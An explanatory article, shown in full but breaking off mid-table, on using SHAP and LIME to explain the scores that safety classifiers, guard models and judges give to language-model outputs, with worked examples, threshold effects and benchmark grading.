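# Explaining AI safety scores with SHAP and LIME, and how far the explanations can be trusted

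## What is a safety score, and what would count as explaining it?

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) are methods for explaining single outputs of a machine-learning model. Each method takes an input and the number the model returned for it, and divides the credit for that number among parts of the input. For a text, the result is usually a list of words, each with a positive or negative weight. LIME dates from 2016 and SHAP from 2017. In their general form, neither needs access to the inside of the model, because both alter the input many times and record how the output changes.

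Developers may want explanations of the scores used in AI safety evaluation. Laboratories test language models on thousands of prompts, and people cannot read all the responses, so a second program, the scorer, does most of the grading. It gives each prompt or response a safety score, which is a number or verdict for how harmful the text is. The language model being tested is the scored model.

### From a text to a reported number

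In an invented example, an evaluator sends a language model the prompt "How do I kill a process that has frozen my computer?" The model tells the user to end the process in the task manager or, if that fails, kill it from the command line. The evaluation software passes the response, often with the prompt, to the scorer, which returns 0.74. The evaluator has already decided to count scores of 0.7 or more as unsafe, so the software records this harmless advice as a violation. If the test has 1,000 prompts and 30 other responses also score 0.7 or more, the published violation rate is 3.1%.

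The word "kill" is known to cause problems. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) use almost the same question in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* to show that a word found mostly in unsafe training prompts can also appear in a benign one.

Four kinds of scorer are in use, and they return different things. A small classifier is trained on labelled texts and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each attribute it covers, such as toxicity or threat. The prompt classifiers that Islam and Surdeanu train have between 22 million and 304 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, usually with a hazard category. The guard models in the same comparison mostly have 1 to 8 billion parameters. A guard model outputs its label as a word, but it also computes a probability for each label,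 which an evaluator can use to get a continuous score.

A judge is a general language model that receives the grading instructions in its prompt. It may return a verdict on one response, a rating on a scale, or a preference between two responses. A checklist breaks the assessment into separate items ("Does the response name a specific poison?"), which a person or a judge answers. Its score is a count or weighted sum of the answers, so each item's contribution is directly visible. Papers use these names loosely, and many call guard models judges.

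The Perspective API, a free service for moderating online comments that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, was for years the standard small classifier. Under the definition in Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation. The sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* receives a toxicity score of 0.9. According to the Jigsaw manager interviewed in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all since used the tool to help evaluate their language models' output. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models.

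As of October 2026 the service still runs, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day and offers no direct help to users who need to move elsewhere. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests in February. The replacements also have problems. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's own competition data, and that the model behind OpenAI's moderation endpoint may change while the endpoint's name stays the same. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma accept a written policy as input, which makes them more flexible but leaves whoever writes the policy to define harm.

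### Thresholds and headline rates

Perspective's documentation, as quoted in a GitHub discussion thread about Detoxify, describes a score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the attribute in question. On this reading, a toxicity score of 0.7 means that seven in ten readers would find the text toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, a mix that no real corpus resembles. In their account, the score reflects the model's confidence under an assumed even split. On either reading, the evaluator still has to choose a cut-off. The GitHub thread suggests starting at 0.7 and adjusting according to one's tolerance for false alarms and misses.

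The choice can decide which of two models looks safer. Suppose that two models each answer ten prompts and that the scorer returns these (invented) numbers:

| | Scores, lowest to highest | Mean score | Unsafe at 0.5 | Unsafe at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.74, 0.91 | 0.465 | 50% | 20% |
| Model B | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.72, 0.81, 0.95 | 0.293 | 30% | 30% |

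Model A produces many borderline responses, while Model B produces mostly safe responses and a few seriously unsafe ones. Model A has the higher violation rate at a threshold of 0.5, but Model B has the higher rate at 0.7, even though the responses and scores haven't changed.

Swapping the scorer can matter even more. *KNOW THY JUDGE* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four openly available safety scorers on the same 100 responses, half of them harmful according to a majority of three human annotators. The scorers missed between 2% and 50% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged between 10% and 22% of the harmless ones. These error rates imply that WildGuard and the HarmBench classifier would both have reported 55% of the responses as unsafe, LLaMA Guard 54% and ShieldGemma 30%, when the true figure was 50%. WildGuard would have reached 55% by catching 49 of the 50 harmful responses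 and flagging 6 harmless ones, while the HarmBench classifier would have caught 44 and flagged 11.

Eiras and colleagues then had another language model rewrite the responses as stories. Human annotators labeled the rewritten responses, and their labels all matched the originals, so the rewriting had not changed which responses were harmful. But the implied rate fell to 39% for the HarmBench classifier and to 17% for ShieldGemma. The sample was only a hundred responses, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gaps are large.

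A scorer may also change without notice. Jigsaw repeatedly retrained Perspective without assigning version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of text openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity section of HELM, a large public benchmark.

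### A current example: AILuminate

MLCommons, a non-profit association, combines all these steps in its AILuminate benchmark and documents them unusually fully. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers twelve hazard categories, from violent crime to unqualified medical or financial advice. Each test item is one prompt and one response. MLCommons keeps 12,000 prompts per language private for the official test and publishes another 12,000 for practice.

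The scorer is an ensemble of several models, including guard models and general models with grading prompts. Each model labels the response as violating or not, with a tunable threshold, and a combining rule turns the labels into one verdict. MLCommons tuned the ensemble to let through as few harmful responses as possible, which caused a high rate of false alarms. It keeps the exact models and the combining rule confidential because a developer who had them could use them as a filter and get a perfect result without having a perfectly safe system.

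Aggregation takes two steps. The first figure is the percentage of violating responses:

S = (unsafe responses ÷ all responses) × 100%

The benchmark then divides S by the corresponding percentage for a reference system to get a ratio, S\*. The reference is a composite of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, using the worse of their two results. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns the grade Very Good, between 0.5 and 1.5 Good, from 1.5 to below 3 Fair, and 3 or more Poor. Only the top grade, Excellent, does not depend on the reference. It requires that at most 0.1% of responses violate the standard, or 12 in 12,000.

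If a system gives 144 violating responses in 12,000, S is 1.2%. With the reference at 2%, the ratio is 0.6 and the grade is Good. If better small models come out and lower the reference to 0.7%, the ratio rises to 1.71 and the grade falls to Fair, even though the system's output hasn't changed. Ghosh and colleagues intend this effect because it raises expectations over time. They also say scorer error is the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and warn that the error band around a result can span several grades.

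MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 Mini Instruct as Good and Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation as Very Good. It adds that a good grade means only that the test found no critical weakness. That caution seems warranted, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several frontier models received Good or Very Good under ordinary use, but safety performance dropped for every model tested when the prompts were adversarial.

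AI laboratories' own reports follow the same pattern but use different rules. The main metric in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies do not disallow, measured on deliberately difficult conversations. The card applies a stricter rule for attackers who adapt over several turns: the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. A model that stayed safe in 99% of independent attempts would pass at a budget of 100 only about 37% of the time. OpenAI also cautions that the figures are not generally comparable with those in older cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports both the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and the rate at which the model refuses benign ones.

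### Three different questions

A developer reading such a report may want to know why the scorer gave a particular text its score, why the model being scored wrote that text, or why the headline rate came out as it did. These questions are easy to confuse, but running SHAP or LIME on the scorer directly addresses only the first.

To explain the frozen computer's score of 0.74, an attribution method needs features, which are the units that will receive credit. Here they might be the words of the response, though sentences or checklist items can also serve. The method then applies masking: it removes or replaces some of the features and sends the altered text back to the scorer. If the score drops to 0.15 whenever "kill" is missing and hardly moves when other words are missing, "kill" will receive a large positive attribution, a signed number for how much a feature raised or lowered the score.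 The developer learns that the scorer reacts wrongly to this word and can repair the scorer.

The attributions normally explain the score before anyone applies the threshold. Two responses that score 0.69 and 0.71 may therefore have nearly identical attributions but opposite verdicts. The verdicts differ because the evaluator set the threshold at 0.7, a choice that the attributions to words in the text don't reflect.

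SHAP and LIME attributions give no information about why the scored model wrote "kill it from the command line", which depends on that model's training and the prompt it received. If a person had typed the same response by hand, the scorer would have received the same text and returned the same 0.74, and SHAP or LIME, run with the same settings and random seed, would have produced the same attributions. It is easiest to mistake attributions for an explanation of the scored model's behavior when the scorer receives the prompt along with the response. A high attribution for a word in the prompt then means that the scorer treated the word as a sign of harm, but it is not evidence that the word led the scored model to answer as it did. To study that, the developer would have to experiment on the scored model itself, for instance by changing the prompt and generating new responses.

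The headline rate also depends on factors such as the choice of prompts, the threshold, the scorer's errors, random variation in the responses and, for AILuminate, the reference system. Attributions can help find some of the scorer's errors. In the invented test with 31 violations, the developer might find that "kill" has the largest attribution in 12 of them, read those 12 and conclude that all are harmless, which would lower the rate from 3.1% to 1.9%. But that correction would come mostly from reading and counting, and searching the flagged responses cannot find harmful ones that the scorer missed. Perspective's toxic labels fell by 49% although the prompts had not changed, and attributions from the later version alone would not have revealed the change.

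SHAP and LIME work by repeatedly querying the scorer with altered texts. Outside developers cannot run either method on the official MLCommons scorer because its ensemble is confidential. They could easily explain a substitute guard model, but the explanation would be about that model rather than the official scorer.

### Faithful, plausible and stable explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it shows what the scorer relies on, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to people. It can be one without the other. Suppose a scorer has learned to flag every prompt that begins with "How do I", and it flags "How do I kill my neighbour?" An explanation that highlights "kill" is plausible but unfaithful, because the scorer relied on the opening words. Those words are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means.

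A developer looking for faults gains most from explanations that are faithful but look wrong. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's early evaluations, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic purely because it names an identity. A faithful explanation of that score gives "gay" a large positive attribution. Readers will find this an absurd reason for calling the sentence toxic, and it is the kind of fault the developer is looking for. A faithful explanation is therefore not evidence that the score is right, since it can accurately describe a bad reason.

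Researchers need separate evidence for plausibility and faithfulness. Islam and Surdeanu train their classifier to mark the words behind each decision, using word labels supplied by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, and they check those labels against human judgement. Agreement with such labels is evidence of plausibility, but it doesn't show whether the classifier used the marked words to reach its decision, so they test faithfulness separately. They also warn that LIME and SHAP may give unfaithful explanations because both methods are post-hoc, meaning they are applied after the scorer has made its prediction.

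Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. If a developer runs LIME twice on the same response with the same scorer, and "kill" ranks first in one run and fourth in the other, the explanation is unstable. Stability alone proves little, since a method that always credited the first word would be perfectly stable. A different random seed should not change the explanation, but a retrained scorer may weigh words differently, so attributions that shift after retraining may reflect a real change. Jigsaw updated its Perspective service without version numbers, so a developer who got different attributions in March and June could not tell whether the explanation was unstable or the scorer had changed.

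## How does SHAP divide a score among the parts of an input?

SHAP treats the words of a text as players in a game, and the text's safety score as the payout they earn together. Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide such payouts in the early 1950s, and game theorists call each player's share the Shapley value. It is the average amount by which the payout changes when that player joins the game, taken over all the orders in which the players could join one at a time.

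The order matters because a word's effect on a score depends on which other words are already there. "Kill" may make an input score as more dangerous when it stands alone, but hardly change the score when "process" and "Linux" are already there.

### A worked example

Take the prompt "How do I kill a process on Linux?" and let only "kill", "process" and "Linux" be features, so that the other words always stay in place. Suppose that a scorer returns these invented unsafe scores when some of the three words are masked:

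| Words left in | Unsafe score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| kill | 0.80 |
| process | 0.05 |
| Linux | 0.05 |
| kill, process | 0.20 |
| kill, Linux | 0.30 |
| process, Linux | 0.05 |
| kill, process, Linux | 0.15 |

This table is the value function, the rule that gives a score to every subset of features. The complete prompt scores 0.15 and the prompt without the three words scores 0.10, so the attributions must add up to the difference, 0.05.

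Three words can join in six orders. If "kill" joins first, the score goes from 0.10 to 0.80, a change of +0.70. If "process" joins next, the score falls to 0.20, a change of −0.60, and "Linux" then brings it down to 0.15, a change of −0.05. The other orders work the same way:

| Order of joining | Change from "kill" | Change from "process" | Change from "Linux" |
|---|---|---|---|
| kill, process, Linux | 0.80 − 0.10 = +0.70 | 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 | 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 |
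| kill, Linux, process | 0.80 − 0.10 = +0.70 | 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15 | 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50 |
| process, kill, Linux | 0.20 − 0.05 = +0.15 | 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 | 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 |
| process, Linux, kill | 0.15 − 0.05 = +0.10 | 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 | 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.00 |
| Linux, kill, process | 0.30 − 0.05 = +0.25 | 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15 | 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 |
| Linux, process, kill | 0.15 − 0.05 = +0.10 | 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.00 | 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 |
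| **Average** | +2.00 ÷ 6 = **+0.333** | −1.00 ÷ 6 = **−0.167** | −0.70 ÷ 6 = **−0.117** |

The three averages add up to 0.05. The developer can see from them that "kill" pushes the score up strongly and that the two technical words push it most of the way back down.

Deleting "kill" lowers the score from 0.15 to 0.05, a fall of only 0.10, even though its SHAP credit is +0.333. Removing one word at a time from the complete prompt is called leave-one-out, and here it gives +0.10 for "kill", −0.15 for "process" and −0.05 for "Linux". These credits add up to −0.10, although the three words together raised the score by 0.05. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, use an even smaller case to prove that leave-one-out credits need not add up to the features' combined effect. If two features produce a score of 1 together and 0 separately, removing either one lowers the score to 0, so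 each gets a credit of 1 and the credits total 2. Leave-one-out is still the right tool for a developer who only wants to know how deleting a word would change the score.

### The formula and its four properties

Listing orders becomes tedious, and many orders repeat the same comparison. "Kill" joins an empty text in two of the six orders above, and in another two it joins a text that already has both other words. The usual formula therefore runs over subsets. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

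φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over all subsets that do not contain i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v is the value function. The second bracket is the change in score when i joins S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features it equals 1/3 when S is empty or has two members, and 1/6 when S has one member. For "kill" this gives

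(1/3 × 0.70) + (1/6 × 0.15) + (1/6 × 0.25) + (1/3 × 0.10) = 0.333

Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a master's thesis on the SHAP library, sets out the four properties that together single out this formula:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the whole payout. Shapley assumed that an empty group earns nothing, but a scorer returns a number even for an empty prompt. Naudot and colleagues therefore measure the total from that starting score, as the example does with 0.15 − 0.10.
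- **Symmetry:** if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ. "Process" and "Linux" both score 0.05 alone, but they differ in combination with "kill" (0.20 against 0.30), so they get different values. If both combinations scored 0.20, each word would get −0.133.
- **Null player:** if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0. A "please" that never changes the score gets nothing.
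- **Additivity:** if v = v₁ + v₂, then φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(v₁) + φᵢ(v₂). When a developer adds a violence score and a self-harm score to get one total, the attributions for the two scores add up to the attributions for the total. This does not carry over to combining rules such as a majority vote or taking the higher score.

Efficiency also assumes that the scorer returns the same number whenever it receives the same text, which a language-model judge may not do.

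### What Lundberg and Lee added

Researchers used Shapley values to explain models before SHAP existed. One early method retrained the model on every subset of its features, which is infeasible for a large classifier. Another, Shapley sampling, avoided retraining by filling in the missing features with values from the training data. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) connected this work with LIME and other methods that had been developed separately.

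They began by treating an explanation as a small model of its own:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is masked, and φ₀ is the starting score. Six existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of this form. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one choice of the φs, the Shapley values, meets three conditions. Local accuracy, which is the same as efficiency, requires g to give the scorer's actual score for the complete input. Missingness requires any feature absent from the original input to get an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that if the scorer changes so that a word's effect on the score rises or stays the same in every combination, the word's attribution does not fall. Any method of this form that gives different numbers therefore violates local accuracy or consistency.

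Consistency helps a developer who is repairing a scorer. If adding "kill" raises the score less in the new version than in the old one, whatever other words are present, the attribution for "kill" cannot go up.

The proof takes the value function as given. It shows that +0.333, −0.167 and −0.117 are the only acceptable division of those eight scores, but the scores themselves could still be the wrong ones to collect. Lundberg and Lee define the score of a subset as the model's expected output given the features in it. For a text, that would mean averaging the model's output over the words that could plausibly fill the gaps. This is hard to compute, so they also offer shortcuts, one of which assumes that features are independent. Researchers still disagree about which definition of a subset's score is right.

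Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit by hand. In one task, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. As with "kill" and "process", the second feature lowers the score that the first one raised. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom's Shapley value is 1. The answers from the 30 participants in this task and the 52 in a second task agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks. This result supports the plausibility of Shapley values on toy problems whose rules the participants knew, but it doesn't test their faithfulness on a text classifier.

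### Why exact values need 2ⁿ scores

Each feature can be present or masked, so n features have 2ⁿ subsets to score. With each word as a feature, a three-word prompt requires 8 scores, a ten-word prompt 1,024, a twenty-word prompt 1,048,576 and a thirty-word prompt more than a billion. A scorer that handles 100 texts a second would take about three hours for the twenty-word prompt and four months for the thirty-word one.

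The developer has to score every subset, because the formula gives each one some weight. Suppose the developer had not measured "kill" with "Linux" and the true score was 0.60 instead of 0.30. The value for "kill" would rise to +0.383, "process" would fall to −0.267 and "Linux" would rise to −0.067. The developer could not infer the missing score from the other seven.

Shortcuts for computing Shapley values exist only where the developer knows something about the scorer's structure; otherwise, the developer has to estimate the values. For a scorer that adds up a weight for each word, Lundberg and Lee calculate the Shapley values directly from the weights, assuming independent features. They also propose Deep SHAP, a faster approximation that works through the layers of a neural network.

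### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates the values by regression, the statistical technique of fitting a line or a weighted sum to data. It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a number of subsets and write each as a row of ones and zeros, such as 1, 0, 1 for "kill" and "Linux" without "process".
2. Build the masked text for each row and send it to the scorer.
3. Give each row a weight that depends only on how many features it keeps.
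4. Find the φs for which g(z) comes closest to the scores, measured by the weighted sum of squared errors.

The weight is what makes the answer a Shapley value. For a subset that keeps s of the n features, Lundberg and Lee derive

weight(s) = (n − 1) ÷ [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of different subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset that keeps one word or nine words has a weight of 0.1, while a subset that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. Texts with only one word left, or only one word gone, thus count most, and they are also the texts that isolate a single word's effect best.

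When s is 0 or n, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so g must match the scorer exactly for the fully masked text and the complete text. In the example, φ₀ is therefore 0.10 and the three attributions must add up to 0.05.

The remaining six subsets all have the same weight, 2 ÷ (3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3, so an ordinary least-squares fit will do. Write k, p and l for the attributions of "kill", "process" and "Linux", and replace l by 0.05 − k − p. The squared errors are then smallest when

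4k + 2p = 1 and 2k + 4p = 0

The solution is k = 0.333 and p = −0.167, which leaves l = −0.117. These values are the averages over the six orders, computed without listing the orders.

The fitted formula matches the scorer poorly between the two fixed points. For "kill" alone, it predicts 0.10 + 0.333 = 0.433, but the scorer returned 0.80. For "process" alone, it predicts −0.067, which is not a possible probability. A weighted sum cannot represent that "process" matters mainly when "kill" is present, so the Shapley value spreads this joint effect over the words involved.

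Scoring all the subsets would again take 2ⁿ model evaluations, so for longer texts KernelSHAP scores only a sample of subsets and returns estimates. Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP's efficiency on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 inputs and one that used 3 of its 100, and repeated each estimate 200 times. KernelSHAP came close to the right values with fewer model evaluations than Shapley sampling. Both trees are much simpler than a guard model scoring a paragraph, so the test is weak evidence of how many samples a text needs. According to Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, computing Shapley values for a language model takes a couple of hundred calls or more, depending on the length of the text, the masking rule and how much the model's output varies.

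### The hierarchical method for text

According to Fulop, the SHAP library explains text classifiers by default with PartitionExplainer rather than KernelSHAP. PartitionExplainer arranges the tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model reads) in a tree. Neighbouring tokens form small groups, small groups form larger ones, and the whole text is at the top.

The procedure first scores the complete text and the fully masked text. It then divides the text into two groups and scores each group with the other masked. A group's credit is the average of how much the score changes when the group is added to the fully masked text and when it is added to the other group. The procedure then divides each group in the same way, once with the neighbouring group masked and once with it present, and averages the results.

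Suppose the tree groups "kill" and "process" and leaves "Linux" by itself. As a unit, "kill process" raises the score from 0.10 to 0.20 when "Linux" is masked and from 0.05 to 0.15 when it is present, so the pair gets +0.10. "Linux" lowers the score by 0.05 whether the pair is masked or present, so it gets −0.05. Within the pair, "kill" gets +0.425 when "Linux" is masked and +0.175 when it is present, for an average of +0.300. "Process" gets −0.325 and −0.075 in the same two cases, for an average of −0.200.

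These differ from the ordinary Shapley values because the tree rules out some orders. "Linux" may join before the pair or after it but never between its two members, which leaves four of the six orders. A tree that groups "process" with "Linux" keeps a different four:

| Method | "kill" | "process" | "Linux" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, all six orders | +0.333 | −0.167 | −0.117 |
| Tree with "kill" and "process" grouped | +0.300 | −0.200 | −0.050 |
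| Tree with "process" and "Linux" grouped | +0.400 | −0.200 | −0.150 |

Each row adds up to 0.05, but the credit for "Linux" is three times as large in the last row as in the second. The developer changed only the grouping, not the prompt or the scorer.

In return, the method needs far fewer scores. The SHAP library's documentation gives the number as roughly proportional to n² for a balanced tree, instead of 2ⁿ. It also lists the advantage that a group's total credit does not depend on how the scorer reacts when masking breaks the group up. For example, the +0.10 for "kill process" does not use the 0.80 that the scorer gave to "kill" alone. This helps if no user would write "kill" without "process", but that 0.80 may be the fault the developer is looking for. For a scorer that only adds up word weights, the results are the ordinary Shapley values whichever tree is used.

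The library's documentation calls the results Owen values, which extend the Shapley value to players in groups. Fulop points out that, strictly speaking, they are a special case of Winter values, which allow groups within groups. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* now mentions both names.

Even n² scores can be too many. A balanced tree over 64 tokens needs about 2,700 scores, but the default limit in an older version of SHAP's *_partition.py* is 500. The code divides the groups with the largest weighted changes in score first. When it reaches the limit, it shares the remaining credit for each undivided group equally among that group's tokens. The result can be coarse. In the film review in SHAP's *text plot*, one passage of 82 tokens appears as a single unit worth 1.306, or about 0.016 per token. A developer who looked only at the token values could conclude that no word in the passage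 mattered much, although the explainer may never have tested those words separately.

### What replaces a masked word

To score the example with "kill" masked, the developer has to decide what text to give the scorer. Deleting the word gives "How do I a process on Linux?", which is ungrammatical. Replacing it with a word such as "start" gives a natural sentence, but the attribution then compares "kill" with "start" rather than with the absence of a word. Mindful Modeler describes a similar approach in which one place name replaces another, and notes that it avoids implausible sentences but changes what the explanation means.

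By default, the text masker in the SHAP library inserts the placeholder that the model's tokenizer reserves for hidden words. If the tokenizer has none, it inserts an ellipsis, as in "How do I … a process on Linux?" The user can choose another placeholder and decide whether a run of masked tokens becomes one placeholder or several. The masker produces one text for each subset and does no averaging, so the value function is the score of that text. This differs greatly from the expected output in Lundberg and Lee's definition. If a guard model gives higher scores to text containing ellipses, the starting score rises and every attribution is measured from that inflated score.

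### Probability or log-odds

A classifier's score is often a probability, but the developer can also explain the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and the scale has no upper or lower limit. The eight scores of the example become:

| Words left in | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | −2.197 |
| kill | 0.80 | +1.386 |
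| process | 0.05 | −2.944 |
| Linux | 0.05 | −2.944 |
| kill, process | 0.20 | −1.386 |
| kill, Linux | 0.30 | −0.847 |
| process, Linux | 0.05 | −2.944 |
| kill, process, Linux | 0.15 | −1.735 |

The same formula now gives +2.207 for "kill", −1.007 for "process" and −0.737 for "Linux". They add up to 0.463, the difference between −1.735 and −2.197 before those two numbers are rounded. "Kill" multiplies the odds of an unsafe label by about 9.1, while "process" multiplies them by 0.37 and "Linux" by 0.48. Together they raise the odds from 1:9 to 3:17, a probability of 0.15.

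Switching from probability to log-odds leaves the ranking of the words unchanged but alters the relative sizes of the individual steps. Adding "kill" to an empty text raises the probability by 0.70, seven times as much as adding it to the other two words. In log-odds, the first increase is only about three times as large as the second (3.584 against 1.210), because log-odds stretch differences between probabilities near 0 or 1.

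This stretching can reverse a ranking. Suppose that "Linux" alone scored 0.001 instead of 0.05. In probabilities, "process" would still lower the score more than "Linux", with −0.159 against −0.133. In log-odds, "Linux" would lower it much more, with −2.06 against −0.35. Probabilities are the better unit for an evaluator who counts scores of 0.7 or more as violations, because it doesn't matter to them whether a harmless fragment scores 0.05 or 0.001. Log-odds are more useful when nearly all of a scorer's outputs are close to 0 or 1, because a rise from 0.990 to 0.999 is a change of only 0.009 in probability but 2.3 in log-odds.

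SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* recommends converting probabilities to log-odds. The best reason to do so is that many classifiers add up evidence on the log-odds scale and turn it into a probability only at the end. The reason given there is that the conversion ensures that the values sum to the model's output, but efficiency guarantees that sum in either unit, as the example shows. The SHAP wrapper for text classifiers leaves the conversion off by default, and ferret, another explanation library, passes probabilities to SHAP. Two developers can therefore publish SHAP values for the same scorer in different units, so a report should name the unit.

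Some scorers return only a label. With a threshold of 0.7, the subset containing only "kill" counts as unsafe (1) and the other seven subsets count as safe (0). The Shapley values are then +0.333 for "kill" and −0.167 each for "process" and "Linux", so the difference between the last two words is lost. Mindful Modeler warns of the same loss of detail with commercial language models that do not reveal their probabilities, because only changes in the most likely output are visible.

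### Adding up fragments of words

Tokenizers often split a word into several tokens, and SHAP gives each token its own value. These values are usually added to get a value for the word, as the library's text plot does when a user clicks on a passage. Addition preserves efficiency. If two tokens have values of +0.30 and −0.20, the word gets +0.10. An average would give +0.05, and the word values would no longer add up to the score.

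Adding up the values of a word's fragments does not always give the value that the word would have had as a single feature. If "kill" and "process" were two fragments of one word, their ordinary Shapley values would add up to +0.167, but the combined word, masked and restored as a unit, would get +0.10. The totals differ because the fragment values include scores for texts that contain half a word. A developer can avoid this by masking whole words, which also reduces the number of features. The hierarchical method also gives the right total if its tree keeps the fragments of each word together. In the first tree above, +0.300 and −0.200 add up to +0.10.

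## How does LIME explain a score with a simpler model?

LIME explains a score by fitting a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the scorer's output on texts similar to the one that was scored. The surrogate is a weighted sum with one coefficient per word, and these coefficients are the attributions. KernelSHAP also fits a weighted sum to the same kind of data, but the two methods can give very different attributions for the same score.

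### The algorithm

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME for any classifier. For a text, it works as follows:

1. Make many versions of the text by deleting random words. The number of deleted words is random too.
2. Send each version to the scorer and record its score.
3. Give each version a weight, which is higher the closer the version is to the original.
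4. Choose at most K words to appear in the explanation.
5. Fit a weighted sum of these words to the recorded scores and report its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here f is the scorer, z runs over the altered versions, and π(z) is the weight of a version. Ω is a penalty on complexity. For text, it is infinite if g uses more than K words and zero otherwise. The weight comes from an exponential kernel,

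π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

where x is the original text, D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use the cosine distance. If a version lacks s of the original's d distinct words, this distance is 1 − √(1 − s/d), so it depends only on how many words are missing. A version without "kill" counts as exactly as close to the original as a version without "please".

According to the LIME library's documentation, the text explainer uses 5,000 versions, a kernel width of 25 and at most ten words by default. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) point out that the code multiplies the distance, which never exceeds 1, by 100, so the effective width is 0.25. Their formula for the code also divides by 2σ² instead of σ². With these settings, a version missing a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, one missing half has 0.50, and one missing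 nine tenths has 0.02.

The library also chooses the words differently from the original paper. Ribeiro and colleagues select them with Lasso, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then fit the chosen words by least squares. With its default of ten words, the library fits all the words, keeps the ten with the largest coefficients, and fits those again by ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients slightly towards zero.

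By default, the LIME library deletes all occurrences of a word at once, and its documentation recommends changing this only for classifiers that use word order. Guard models and judges do use word order. With the other setting, each occurrence is a separate feature, and the library replaces it with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting it.

Such a list of words can reveal that a classifier has learned a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and was right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high importance to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned to treat the word as evidence of atheism.

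### Fitting a surrogate to the eight scores

The prompt "How do I kill a process on Linux?" has only eight versions if "kill", "process" and "Linux" are the features, so there is no need to sample. If all eight get the same weight, the best-fitting surrogate is

g = 0.2375 + 0.30k − 0.20p − 0.15l

where k, p and l are 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not. With equal weights, each coefficient is simply a difference between two averages. The four versions with "kill" have a mean score of 0.3625 and the four without it have a mean of 0.0625, which gives +0.30.

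| Words left in | Scorer | Surrogate | Scorer minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.2375 | −0.1375 |
| kill | 0.80 | 0.5375 | +0.2625 |
| process | 0.05 | 0.0375 | +0.0125 |
| Linux | 0.05 | 0.0875 | −0.0375 |
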